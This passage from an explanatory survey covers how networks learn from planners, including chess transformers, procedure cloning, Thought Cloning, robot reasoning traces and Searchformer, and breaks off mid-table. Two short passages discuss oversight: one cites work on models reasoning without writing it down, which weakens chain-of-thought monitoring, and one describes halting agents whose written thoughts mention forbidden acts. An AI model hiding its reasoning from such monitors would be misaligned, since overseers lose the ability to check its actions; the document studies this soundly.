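Networks that copy a planner's choices also play worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the 9-million-parameter transformer's rating dropped from 2054 to 1539. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar network trained on Stockfish 17. That network played legal moves on boards very different from its training data, but it was weaker than engines that search when playing Fischer random chess.

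### Moves or values?

Ruoss and colleagues also used networks of 9 million parameters to compare behavioural cloning of the chosen move with training on a richer label, either the value of the position or the value of every legal move. The ratings below are relative to behavioural cloning.

| Label | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
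| Chosen move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Value of every move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so scoring all of them yields about 30 times as many examples from the same games. Training each network on 40 million examples removed that advantage, and both value-trained networks finished about 250 points ahead of the cloned one.

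Ruoss and colleagues think the chosen move carries less information. Picking one of 30 moves gives at most 4.9 bits, whereas placing each of the 30 in one of 128 bands gives up to 210. But the value of a position is a single number with at most 7 bits, so information per label does not obviously explain a lead of 264 points.

Part of the position-value network's lead may come from what amounts to a search one move deep. A program tries each legal move and the network scores every resulting position, whereas the cloned network picks a move in one pass. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the label with that of about 30 times more computation per move. Leela's networks show the same pattern. Choosing moves by value in this way gives a tournament rating of 2418, against 2292 for the move-proposing network.

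Better answers from the expert did not help the small network. When Stockfish spent 0.5 seconds on each move instead of 0.05, the share of puzzles the network solved went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The network was apparently too small to benefit from the better answers.

Training a network on a planner's choices sometimes works better than training it on the planner's values. Guo and colleagues made an early attempt at copying a planner in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (2014). Their planner ran a tree search on the game emulator and was far too slow to play in real time, so they trained fast networks on its output. On several of the seven games, a network that predicted the planner's chosen action scored higher than one that predicted its values.

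### A search that hesitates between three moves

Monte Carlo tree search offers another label at no extra cost, which is how often it tried each move. Anthony, Tian and Barber compared this label with the chosen move in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which introduced a method called Expert Iteration. The chosen move gives the usual cloning loss, and the visit counts N(s, a) and N(s) give a second one:

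L_chosen = −log π(a\* | s)

L_visits = −Σ_a [N(s, a) / N(s)] · log π(a | s)

where a\* is the move the search finally played. Suppose that out of 100 visits a search gave 48 to move A, 46 to move B and 6 to move C, and then played A. Consider two learners that both give A a probability of one half:

| | A | B | C | Loss on chosen move | Loss on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits | 48% | 46% | 6% | | |
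| Learner 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.00 bit | 1.27 bits |
| Learner 2 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.00 bit | 2.54 bits |

The chosen move does not distinguish the two learners, but the visit frequencies show that Learner 2 is much worse, because it treats a poor move as a serious alternative. The visit frequencies are also more stable. If random variation in a second search gave A 46 visits and B 48, the chosen-move label would flip from A to B, while the visit label would change by two percentage points.

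Anthony and colleagues compared two networks trained to imitate a search on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. One network learned from the moves the search chose, and the other learned from how often the search visited each move. The second was about 50 rating points stronger, although both predicted the search's favourite move about equally well. Its advantage therefore probably came from the moves it chose when it missed the favourite.

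Visit frequencies restore some of the information about rejected moves that cloning drops, but not why the search rejected them. The six visits to C might have revealed the loss of a queen four moves later, but the label contains only the number 6. The frequencies also don't show how good the position is, since a search can divide its visits the same way whether every move wins or every move loses.

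Expert Iteration uses a network trained on a planner's choices to improve the planner. The network guides the next round of search, which produces better labels for the network to train on. The network can surpass the planner it started with, but only because a planner with a simulator keeps searching throughout training. Leela and DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learn in a similar way.

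Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, isolated one step of this loop by training new networks on a fixed set of games from a Leela run in which the search examined 600 positions per move. Networks trained on games by quite different architectures reached nearly the same strength. This suggested to Monroe and colleagues that the strength of the search-assisted player matters far more than its network's architecture. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of Chessformer outperforms their own transformers at similar sizes with less computation, because of design features specific to chess.

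Miłosz and colleagues started from the released Chessformer network and asked what imitation had failed to teach it. They note that visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search, and that the training games, which were played with search, contain different positions from those the network reaches on its own. To address both problems, they had the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on mates in four, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

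In 71% of its failures, the original network had ranked the winning move second. The extra training moved such second choices up to first, but it recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This supports using visit frequencies as labels, because they leave the second-best move with some probability that later training can increase.

Search still gives the strongest play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a 2026 study of language models and chess, quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both using search. These ratings are on yet another scale.

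### How much computation fits into one pass

A transformer computes its output by passing the input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Each layer can do many things in parallel, but it can't use results from later layers. A search has no such limit because it can call the network repeatedly. Leela's network in the tournament had 15 blocks of layers, so if 400 simulations each call it in turn, information passes through 6,000 blocks in sequence before the engine moves.

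Merrill and Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for transformers with a fixed number of layers, in which the number of digits per calculation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Threshold circuits of fixed depth, which also appear in the hardness results for learning from pairs, can simulate every such transformer. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Deciding whether a route exists between two nodes of a directed graph is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If such a transformer could solve it for graphs of every size, NL would lie within TC⁰, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

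For generalised chess, played on boards of any size, the limit does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, which rules out fixed-depth transformers along with every other fast method.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited size. On a board of 64 squares, a large enough table of answers would play perfectly in one step, so the theorems do not show that any particular network must fall short of Stockfish. They also do not imply that a network needs one layer for each step of the expert's algorithm, because the network may find a faster method. In the eleven-cell maze, breadth-first search needs six rounds to reach the goal. A parallel method can first work out which cells lie within one move of each other, then combine those facts to cover two moves, then four, then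 eight. Three doublings are enough for this maze, and ten for any maze of 1,000 cells. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve such route problems if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of their chess networks while holding the number of parameters constant. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, those with 8 solved 79.5%, those with 16 solved 81.3%, and those with 32 solved 79.5%. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, so single results are noisy. Too few layers clearly hurt, but going beyond about 8 helped these small networks little, possibly because the deeper ones also had narrower layers.

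A network that writes down intermediate results and reads them back does not have the same limit, because each symbol it writes allows another pass through all its layers. This is the main theoretical reason to expect traces to do more than reduce the number of examples needed.

### Correct paths that teach the wrong rule

A network can also have enough layers for a planning problem and still fail to learn it from correct solutions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, showed this with a task called *path-star*. The graph consists of several arms that meet only at the start, as in this small example:

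```
S -> 7 -> 2 -> 9
S -> 4 -> 8 -> 1
S -> 3 -> 6 -> 5
```

The network receives the nine links in random order, along with the start S and the goal. If the goal is 1, it has to write the path S, 4, 8, 1. Each training example uses a new graph with new labels, so the network cannot succeed by memorising paths. An easy method is to begin at the goal and follow the links backwards to the start.

During training, the network predicts each node from the links and the *correct* nodes before it. Given 4, it can predict 8 without using the goal, because only one link leaves 4. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after S. To choose between 7, 4 and 3, the network needs the backward method. Once the network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn that method. It then has to learn the whole method from the label for the first choice alone, and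 in these experiments it did not. At test time, the network picks an arm at random and then follows it without error, usually to the wrong end.

More data does not remove the shortcut, because it fits every correct path equally well. The failure is also hard to see in the average score. With three arms of ten steps each, a network using the shortcut predicts 93% of the expert's choices correctly but reaches the goal only a third of the time.

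*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirms that performance stays at chance on graphs of several sizes. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) finds that the network learns to predict the start node first, then the goal, which always comes at the same place, and then the nodes it can predict with the shortcut. It overfits the first choice, so its accuracy there improves on the training examples but stays at chance on new ones.

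But the same paper proves that a transformer can in principle solve the task, and shows that ordinary next-node training can succeed in other set-ups, such as training on the same graph with several different goals. *Deep sequence models* reports success when all the examples come from one fixed graph, which the network can store in its weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that their version of the task becomes easy if the network writes the path backwards from the goal. Reversing the path makes each step of the method a separate, easy prediction, without adding any information. The walk back in the breadth-first trace has the same order.

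Path-star therefore shows that a network trained on correct choices can learn a rule that involves no planning, even when it could represent a rule that does. It is less clear how often this happens outside such puzzles. The chess networks also had to make a difficult first choice in every position, and they learned to make it well.

### Looking ahead without being shown how

Some chess networks seem to have learned part of the search that their training data left out. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's move-proposing network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square at a time with numbers from another position and measured how the output changed. Replacing the numbers for the square where the player would move next, after the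 opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that carry information from that future move back to the present one. A simple classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead from the internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

The classifier alone would show only that the information is present. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the network's choice depends on that information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines of play considered at once, though this varied a lot between positions.

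A network can represent the right move internally and still not play it. Earlier work reviewed by Miłosz and colleagues found tactical puzzles in which the middle layers favour the winning move but the last layers replace it with a safer-looking one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines such "forgotten" puzzles and attributes the errors to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. Copying the search more faithfully would fix these errors only if the network also relied on the search to choose its move.

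Leela's look-ahead is strong evidence that copying choices can teach more than surface patterns. Its networks trained on the results of search, never on a written record of it, and still learned to represent future moves. But they do this within a small number of layers. The version in Lin and colleagues' *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) has 15 layers, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100 using a single pass per move. Nobody has shown that such a network can examine a line, reject it and try another as many times as the position requires.

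### Reasoning that language models do not write down

Language models raise the same question of how much a network can compute in one forward pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. This ability improves with some changes of architecture and as the underlying model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and it falls as pretraining improves. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Both works treat improvement in this ability as a safety concern, because developers read the written reasoning to check what a model is doing.

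Extra layers seem to explain little of the improvement. Wallstreetcn's Chinese edition of a 2026 article by Sebastian Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computational depth of current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, better pretraining mostly teaches models to do more with a similar number of sequential steps, perhaps by storing useful intermediate results or finding shorter methods. So if a network today fails to learn a planner from its choices, a better-trained network of the same depth may succeed.

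The fixed-depth theorems still apply to such models whenever they answer in a single pass. A *looped transformer* performs more sequential steps per word by sending the data through the same layers several times. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works like this and hides its reasoning as a result. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) disputes the second claim and argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and need to backtrack less. If the number of loops is fixed, the number of steps per word is fixed too, while a search can run longer on a harder problem.

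## How does procedure cloning use the expert's intermediate steps?

Procedure cloning, which Yang and colleagues designed for experts that are programs, trains a network on logs of the program's intermediate results. The network learns to generate these results step by step, using earlier steps as input, so it can run longer on a harder problem. At test time it receives only the state and has to generate the steps itself.

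### The expert as a chain of steps

Yang and colleagues split the expert's program into parts Π₀, Π₁, …, Π_L, Π_(L+1). The first part turns the state s into an initial *computation state* x₀, such as the contents of the program's variables. The next L parts update it one after another, and the last part turns the result into an action:

x₀ = Π₀(s)

x_ℓ = Π_ℓ(x_(ℓ−1)) for ℓ = 1, …, L

a ~ Π_(L+1)(x_L)

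The trace is the sequence x = (x₀, …, x_L), and each training example is a triple (s, x, a). The engineer decides how finely to divide the program, so one part might be a single pass through a loop or a whole function.

For breadth-first search, x₀ is the maze and each later x_ℓ is an array with one entry per cell. The entry records whether the search has reached the cell, which move it used to get there, and whether the walk back has passed through. The program saves a copy of the array each time the frontier advances and at each step of the walk back. In the eleven-cell maze with the start at C1 and the goal at B4, that gives six arrays for the search and six for the walk back. In the last array, the entry for C1 holds the move *up*.

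The learner models the trace and the action together. By the chain rule of probability,

p(a, x | s) = p(a | x, s) · p(x₀ | s) · ∏ p(x_ℓ | x₀, …, x_(ℓ−1), s)

where the product runs over ℓ = 1 to L. Each step may depend on everything before it, as each word does in a language model, so this *autoregressive* form suits a transformer. It also works when the log is incomplete. If every computation state holds all that the program needs for its next step, a simpler form is enough:

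p(a, x | s) = p(a | x_L) · p(x₀ | s) · ∏ p(x_ℓ | x_(ℓ−1))

This second form is preferable when demonstrations are scarce, and the maze experiments use it. In those experiments, a single network produces every step, as in the learning theory, where one rule f is applied repeatedly.

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the joint probability:

J_PC = E[ −log p(a | x, s) − Σ log p(x_ℓ | x₀, …, x_(ℓ−1), s) − log p(x₀ | s) ]

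Dropping the last two terms and removing x from the first leaves E[−log π(a | s)], which is the loss for behavioural cloning.

During training, the network predicts each step from the expert's correct earlier steps. At test time, it predicts the first array from the maze, then each later array from its own previous prediction. It stops when an array marks the robot's own cell as part of the walk back, and the robot makes the move stored there. If this hasn't happened after 100 arrays, the robot moves at random. The network never calls the search program or a simulator.

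### The trace as a side task

There is an older way to use such information, which is to predict it as a side task. One network has two outputs, the action and the trace, and engineers hope that features useful for the second will improve the first. In symbols,

p(a, x | s) = π(a | s) · p(x | s)

Yang and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the action and the trace are independent once the state is known. They argue that the assumption fails when the planner computes the action from the trace.

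In terms of probabilities, a deterministic planner satisfies the assumption that the trace and the action are independent given the maze, because the maze determines them both, so either model can represent the expert perfectly. The assumption fails only when some randomness is left over, for example when the planner picks randomly between two equally short routes and the trace records which one it picked.

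More importantly, π(a | s) in the side-task model still has to compute the move from the maze in one pass, whereas the last factor in procedure cloning only has to read one entry of the final array. A side-task network could reproduce the search through the upper corridor without a mistake and still send the robot to the right, because it doesn't compute the move from that search.

### Results in unseen mazes

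The first experiment used mazes with long, winding corridors. Learners trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts with one expert route through each, then had to reach the goal from random starting points in 10 new layouts. In mazes of 32 by 32 cells, behavioural cloning never reached the goal in a new layout, although it succeeded nearly every time in its training layouts. Its network had enough capacity to fit the expert routes but had not learned how to find a route through a new maze. Yang and colleagues report up to 100% success for procedure cloning.

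They also tried three other remedies. *Data augmentation*, which trains on randomly cropped, shifted and zoomed copies of the mazes, helped in mazes of 16 by 16 cells but not in the larger ones. Predicting the search arrays as a side task had the same result. A *value iteration network* has a built-in planner that keeps a value for each cell and repeatedly updates it from the neighbouring cells, for 10, 20 or 40 rounds depending on maze size. It did not generalise here, probably because it needs far more data. Its inventors had trained it on 5,000 mazes with seven routes each.

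These baselines matter because procedure cloning both adds labels for the intermediate steps and gives the network much more computation. The behaviourally cloned network has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the maze, followed by a couple of ordinary layers. Procedure cloning runs its five convolutional layers again for every array, so a trace of 60 arrays sends the data through 300 layers in sequence.

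| | One pass | Many passes |
|---|---|---|
| No labels for the steps | Behavioural cloning | Value iteration network |
| Labels for the steps | Side task | Procedure cloning |

Only the bottom right-hand method worked in the large mazes, which suggests that the labels and the computation are both necessary, but the evidence for the labels is weaker than the table suggests. The value iteration network differs from the others in much more than its lack of labels. In 40 rounds it can also carry information about the goal only 40 cells, which may not be far enough for a winding corridor in a 32 by 32 grid. A cleaner test, which Yang and colleagues don't report, would run the procedure-cloning network for the same number of passes and train it only on the final move.

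The format of the trace probably also helped a lot. Sixty arrays of 32 by 32 cells contain 61,440 labelled entries, whereas a state-action pair contains one move. Most of those entries follow a simple local rule: an open cell joins the search if one of its neighbours has already joined. Convolutional layers are very good at learning such rules, and this one is the same in every maze, which would explain how five layouts could be enough. It also fits the results of another test, where procedure cloning again came out well ahead after training on mazes with tunnels and being tested on mazes with open floors or solid blocks. Logging the same search as a list of coordinates would have lost most of this advantage.

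Long traces are also prone to drift, because one wrong array can make all the later ones wrong. If each of 60 arrays is right with probability 99%, the whole trace is right 55% of the time. In the 16 by 16 mazes, this drift was a real problem with five training layouts but negligible with ten.

### A walking robot, a pair of arms and five small games

A simulated four-legged "ant" had to solve the same route-finding problem while also controlling its legs. Its expert used breadth-first search to choose the next nearby waypoint and a separate controller to walk there. Yang and colleagues cloned the search and passed the predicted waypoint to a second network that moved the joints. With five routes per training maze, procedure cloning consistently beat behavioural cloning in new mazes of 10 by 10 and 13 by 13 cells, while augmentation and the side task helped less. The side-task network did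 about as well as procedure cloning on the training mazes, so its weakness was again in generalising to new ones.

But the rival networks had a harder task, because they had to compress the maze into a fixed-length list of numbers and then find the route and move the legs at the same time. Separating route-finding from leg movement may account for part of the gain, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

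The sweeping task had a much shorter trace. Two robot arms with spatulas had to push a pile of particles into two bowls. The expert was a script that had access to the exact positions of the objects, while the learner received only a camera image and the positions of the arms' tips. The trace was a single target point, either the centre of the pile or the position of a bowl, depending on what the script was doing. The learner predicted this point from the image and then predicted the arm movements from the point.

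With 1,000 demonstrations, procedure cloning put 83.9% of the particles in the bowls, against 78.2% for the best earlier method, a form of behavioural cloning. Both figures are the best score at any stage of training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The lead of 5.7 points is modest next to the maze result but easier to interpret, because predicting a target point added very little computation to a network that already predicted its twelve movement values one after another. The label more likely helped by indicating which feature of the image mattered. The side-task network trained on the same label and did worse, which supports using the point to predict the action.

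The last set of experiments used MinAtar, a collection of five miniature Atari games. The expert was the Monte Carlo tree search from the first section. Its full tree is awkward to log, so the trace kept only the best sequence of moves the search found. The trace starts with a picture of the game 15 moves ahead, then lists the actions that lead there in reverse order, ending with the action to take now. If the best sequence is "left, right, goal", the learner writes *goal, right, left* and then moves left.

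The expert's tree search had planned in games where every action took effect. The tests used new random seeds and made the games harder. One change made a game repeat the previous action, with probability 0.1, instead of carrying out the new one. Procedure cloning earned the highest average reward of the imitation methods in all five games with repeats, and in the three games whose difficulty can rise during play. The tree search performed poorly with repeats, and Yang and colleagues say it would have needed extensive tuning.

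The result supports committing to a plan before choosing the first move, but it doesn't show that the network learned tree search. The trace contains none of the branches that the search rejected, and no visit counts or values. The learner first predicts the picture 15 moves ahead in one pass, before writing any actions, so everything the search did to find that future has to happen in that pass. Working backwards from the picture is then comparatively easy, much as writing the path backwards made the path-star puzzle easy. The trace also supplied 15 action labels for each state, where behavioural cloning had one.

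### Costs and hand-made formats

Yang and colleagues name extra computation as one of two main limitations. The network starts a new search after every move. In the eleven-cell maze, it needs 12 passes to choose the first move, 10 for the second, and so on down to 2, for a total of 42 passes, compared with 6 for behavioural cloning.

Someone also has to design the trace. It consisted of arrays for the mazes, a single point for the robot arms, and a picture with a reversed list of actions for the games. Designing one for a new application may take some trial and error.

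*Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (Jia, Thumuluri et al., 2024) avoids the design work by grouping neighbouring, similar actions in a demonstration into short skills and treating the observations at the boundaries as the steps of a plan. A transformer then learns to predict these steps along with the actions. The method beat strong baselines on tasks where a robot handles objects, even with imperfect demonstrations. However, because its planning steps are moments from the demonstration itself, they can show a learner how a task divides up but not what the expert considered and rejected.

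### Thought Cloning

A trace can also be in plain language. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, propose training agents on recordings of people who think aloud while they act. At each time step t, one network writes a thought th_t, and a second network chooses the action with that thought as part of its input. The loss is

Σ_t [ −α log π_u(th_t | m, o₁…o_t, th₁…th_(t−1)) − log π_l(a_t | m, o₁…o_t, th_t) ]

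where m is the mission, o₁…o_t are the observations so far, and α sets the weight of the thoughts, which was 2 in the experiments. This is close to the autoregressive form of procedure cloning, except that the trace is spread over the whole task, one short sentence per step.

No human supplied any of the thoughts in the training data, although the paper's subtitle is "Learning to Think while Acting by Imitating Human Thinking". The data came from BabyAI, a grid world of nine rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes, where the agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it. BabyAI includes a hand-coded solver that can plan a solution to any mission. Hu and Clune wrote rules that translate the solver's internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore", and collected a million demonstrations. They inserted short bursts of random thoughts and actions to make the data messier.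 The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can imitate a rule-based planner whose subgoals are translated into English. Hu and Clune propose learning from real people, perhaps from narrated videos, but do not test it in this paper.

| Method | Parameters | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
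| Behavioural cloning, larger network, more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning without thought labels | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% |

Thought Cloning cut the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%. Four times the parameters and twice the data together reduced it only to 7.3%.

The model in the fourth row is nearly the control that the maze experiments lacked. It has the same pair of networks as Thought Cloning, but the first passes unlabelled numbers to the second, and both train only on actions. It did much worse than ordinary cloning, which is decent evidence that extra computation alone did not produce the gain. But its success rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so the poor result may mostly show that this arrangement is hard to train without labels.

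Thought Cloning's advantage grew on missions longer or more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's correct ones, the agent performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions. The action network could therefore carry out a good plan, and most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong subgoal.

An early version of the agent trained only with the solver's correct thoughts as input, so it never practised recovering from a wrong one. In one test it decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and was still trying at step 2,880. This is the drift problem from behavioural cloning, but in the thoughts instead of the states. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training produced nonsense such as "pickup door door", but gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own solved the problem.

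Hu and Clune noticed this failure by reading the agent's thoughts, and they argue that readable thoughts make agents safer and easier to fix. They measured how often an action, such as picking something up, appeared in the agent's thoughts before the agent did it, and the score was close to perfect even on unfamiliar missions. They then stopped the agent whenever its thoughts mentioned one of three forbidden acts: touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. This prevented almost all violations without retraining.

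These results are encouraging, but the case was easy. The thoughts came from fixed templates, so a simple rule could detect the forbidden ones. The agent had also learned to act from thoughts that nearly always matched the actions, and nothing in its training encouraged it to act differently from what it wrote. It isn't clear how well these results would hold for a system trained on real human commentary, where people often leave out what they are about to do or explain it wrongly.

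### Written reasoning for robots

Robot researchers now use traces on a much larger scale, mostly with *vision-language-action models*, which are networks first trained on images and text and then trained to output robot movements. The demonstrations often come from people who steer a robot arm without recording their reasoning. Other AI models therefore write the reasoning afterwards, typically as a plan, the current subtask, a description of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and the objects.

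That makes it a reconstruction, which may have little to do with how the person chose the movement. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) treats the useful reasoning as a hidden variable because no oracle exists to check whether a thought informs a movement.

Training on such reasoning still helps, and Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, considered three explanations. The reasoning might teach the network better internal features, make the task easier to learn in stages, or simply give the network more computation before it acts. They built a training variant for each explanation and tested the variants on a simulated benchmark of 90 household tasks, including versions with moved objects and distractions. They also tested the most promising variants on a real robot arm.

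| Use of the reasoning | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Write the reasoning, then act | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Train with the reasoning sometimes left out, then act without it | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Learn to write the reasoning first, then learn to act without it | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Show it during training, but never train the network to write it | 70.3% | not tested |
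| Predict it as a side task | 69.3% | not tested |
| 100 empty tokens before the action | 63.9% | not tested |

The empty tokens gave the network more computation but no added content, and it performed worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that a lack of computation was not what limited performance, at least in their one-billion-parameter model. The side task was again one of the weakest ways to use the labels. They suspect this is because the network learns actions and reasoning at the same time but in largely separate parts, so the good features develop too late to improve the actions.

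The third row is surprising after the maze results. In simulation, a network trained with reasoning kept nearly all of the gain when it stopped writing any. But on the real robot, it did 17 points worse than the network that wrote its reasoning out, and it tended to pick up the wrong object or bump into things. Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the network to absorb the reasoning. Real tasks varied more, so it still helped to write down the object's location. There were only about 111 real trials per method, so the eight-point gap between the best two methods on the real robot could easily be chance, but the 17-point gap is less likely to be.

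The main reason to skip writing out the reasoning is speed. The reasoning model produced only about one action per second, even on a top-end chip, while the models that act directly produced three or four per second on a slower chip.

Some parts of the reasoning are more useful than others. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tests them one at a time on a model that writes its reasoning before acting. On a difficult simulated benchmark, the model succeeded 19.0% of the time without any reasoning. Training it to describe the next movement added 4.1 percentage points, and training it to predict the gripper's path added 4.8. Stating the goal, listing the plan and explaining the choice each lowered success by about one point when used alone. All the parts together added 8.2 points, so the high-level parts seem to help only alongside something the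 robot can act on directly.

Inaccurate labels hurt the model's performance. Software had labelled the positions of objects and grippers in the large training collection, and its labels jittered between almost identical frames. Pretraining on one set of this data, with only the object positions as reasoning, lowered the model's score by 6.1 points. The drop shrank to 1.0 points when some training examples left out the reasoning. Even then, adding more datasets eventually hurt a model that wrote its reasoning before acting. With four datasets, it scored 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on the various parts of the benchmark than it did without this pretraining, apparently because errors in its reasoning carried over into its actions.

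*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* proposes ERVLA, a model that learns from reasoning during training but doesn't write any when it acts. On a simulated test with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, ERVLA scored 86.9%, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without reasoning labels. On the difficult benchmark, the scores were 53.2% and 40.9%. Extra computation can't explain these gaps, because neither version writes reasoning when it acts. The gaps are therefore the clearest evidence in this group that the labels themselves improve what a network learns.

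This seems to contradict the maze results, where a network that learned the steps but did not write them out failed completely in the larger layouts. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Finding a route through a long maze takes many steps that depend on one another, and a network with a few layers can't do them all in one pass. Choosing a gripper's next movement probably takes far fewer steps, but the network has to notice the right object. If that is correct, writing out the steps should matter most when the expert actually searched, and robots that mainly need to recognise things can often do without it.

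The evidence from physical robots is weaker. ERVLA completed 55% of 20 real tasks, against 24% for an older model that writes its reasoning before acting and 53% for π0.5, a leading robot model. Its lead over π0.5 was larger, 42% to 31%, when the instructions described an object indirectly, as in "put away the object that is not a fruit". But π0.5 had also trained on reasoning data, and each task had only five trials, so we can't tell from these results how much the reasoning labels contributed.

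## Do models trained on search traces plan better than models trained on solutions?

The traces for the miniature Atari games left out every branch that the tree search had rejected. Since 2024, several groups have written out entire searches as text, including the rejected branches, and compared transformers trained on this text with models trained on finished solutions. The search-trained model usually does better when both learn from the same problems. When both also get the same amount of computation at test time, which one does better depends on the problem.

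### Writing a branching search as text

A search branches, whereas a language model writes one token after another. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turn A* into text by logging two kinds of event. A "create" line means that A* has opened a place, a "close" line means that it has closed the place, and each line ends with the cost so far and the estimated cost still to go. For the eleven-cell maze from the first section, with ties going to the place created first, the log looks like this:

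```
create  C1  c0  c4
close   C1  c0  c4
create  B1  c1  c3
create  C2  c1  c3
close   B1  c1  c3
create  A1  c2  c4
close   C2  c1  c3
create  C3  c2  c2
close   C3  c2  c2
create  D3  c3  c3
close   A1  c2  c4
...
close   B4  c6  c0
plan    C1  B1  A1  A2  A3  A4  B4
```

After D3, the search leaves the right-hand corridor and goes back to A1 in the upper one. The full log has 22 lines before the plan. In the original format, which gives each cell two coordinates, the search takes 110 tokens and the plan takes 21. The difference is larger on harder problems, and in Lehnert and colleagues' experiments the logs made the sequences 10 to 100 times longer.

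The other common test problem is Countdown, in which a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. A depth-first search follows one line of calculation to its end before it goes back and tries another. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, print a search for 25 from the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8. Shortened and in simpler notation, it runs:

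```
have 56 58 15 8, want 25
  58 - 56 = 2         left: 15 8 2
    8 x 2 = 16        left: 15 16
      15 + 16 = 31    not 25
      16 - 15 = 1     not 25
  return to 15 8 2
    15 + 8 = 23       left: 2 23
      2 + 23 = 25     goal
```

The original text also numbers every position, so that the model can name the one it returns to. A solution-only example would contain just the three correct calculations, so it wouldn't show a model what to do after multiplying 8 by 2 and getting stuck.

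Even a full A* log does not record which earlier entry led to each new one. This hardly matters in a maze, because a new cell always comes from the cell that the search closed last. But a conclusion in a logical proof may depend on several earlier ones, so in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) list the premises and the rule for every step.

### Searchformer

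Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers from scratch on mazes. Solution-only models wrote the plan straight after reading the maze, which amounts to behavioural cloning of a whole route. Trace-trained models first wrote a log of the A* search, then the plan.

In one test, a model's output counted as correct only if it matched that of A* token for token. The trace-trained models' outputs ran to thousands of tokens, yet they matched on more than 90% of new mazes. The solution-only models did worse, even though their outputs were only about a tenth as long. Their accuracy dropped sharply with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, and adding parameters did little to help. Even the smallest trace-trained model, with 15 million parameters, beat much larger solution-only models, and the gap widened as the mazes grew.

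Both kinds of model trained for 400,000 steps of 16 sequences each. But the trace-trained models' sequences were much longer, so those models processed far more tokens in training and did far more computation on each new maze. The experiment therefore shows that models learn more from a limited supply of mazes when trained on search traces, but not that traces are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

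The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes on to docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The boards were 7 by 7 cells with two boxes. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 200 new puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Parameters | Training | Solved | Solved by a shortest plan |
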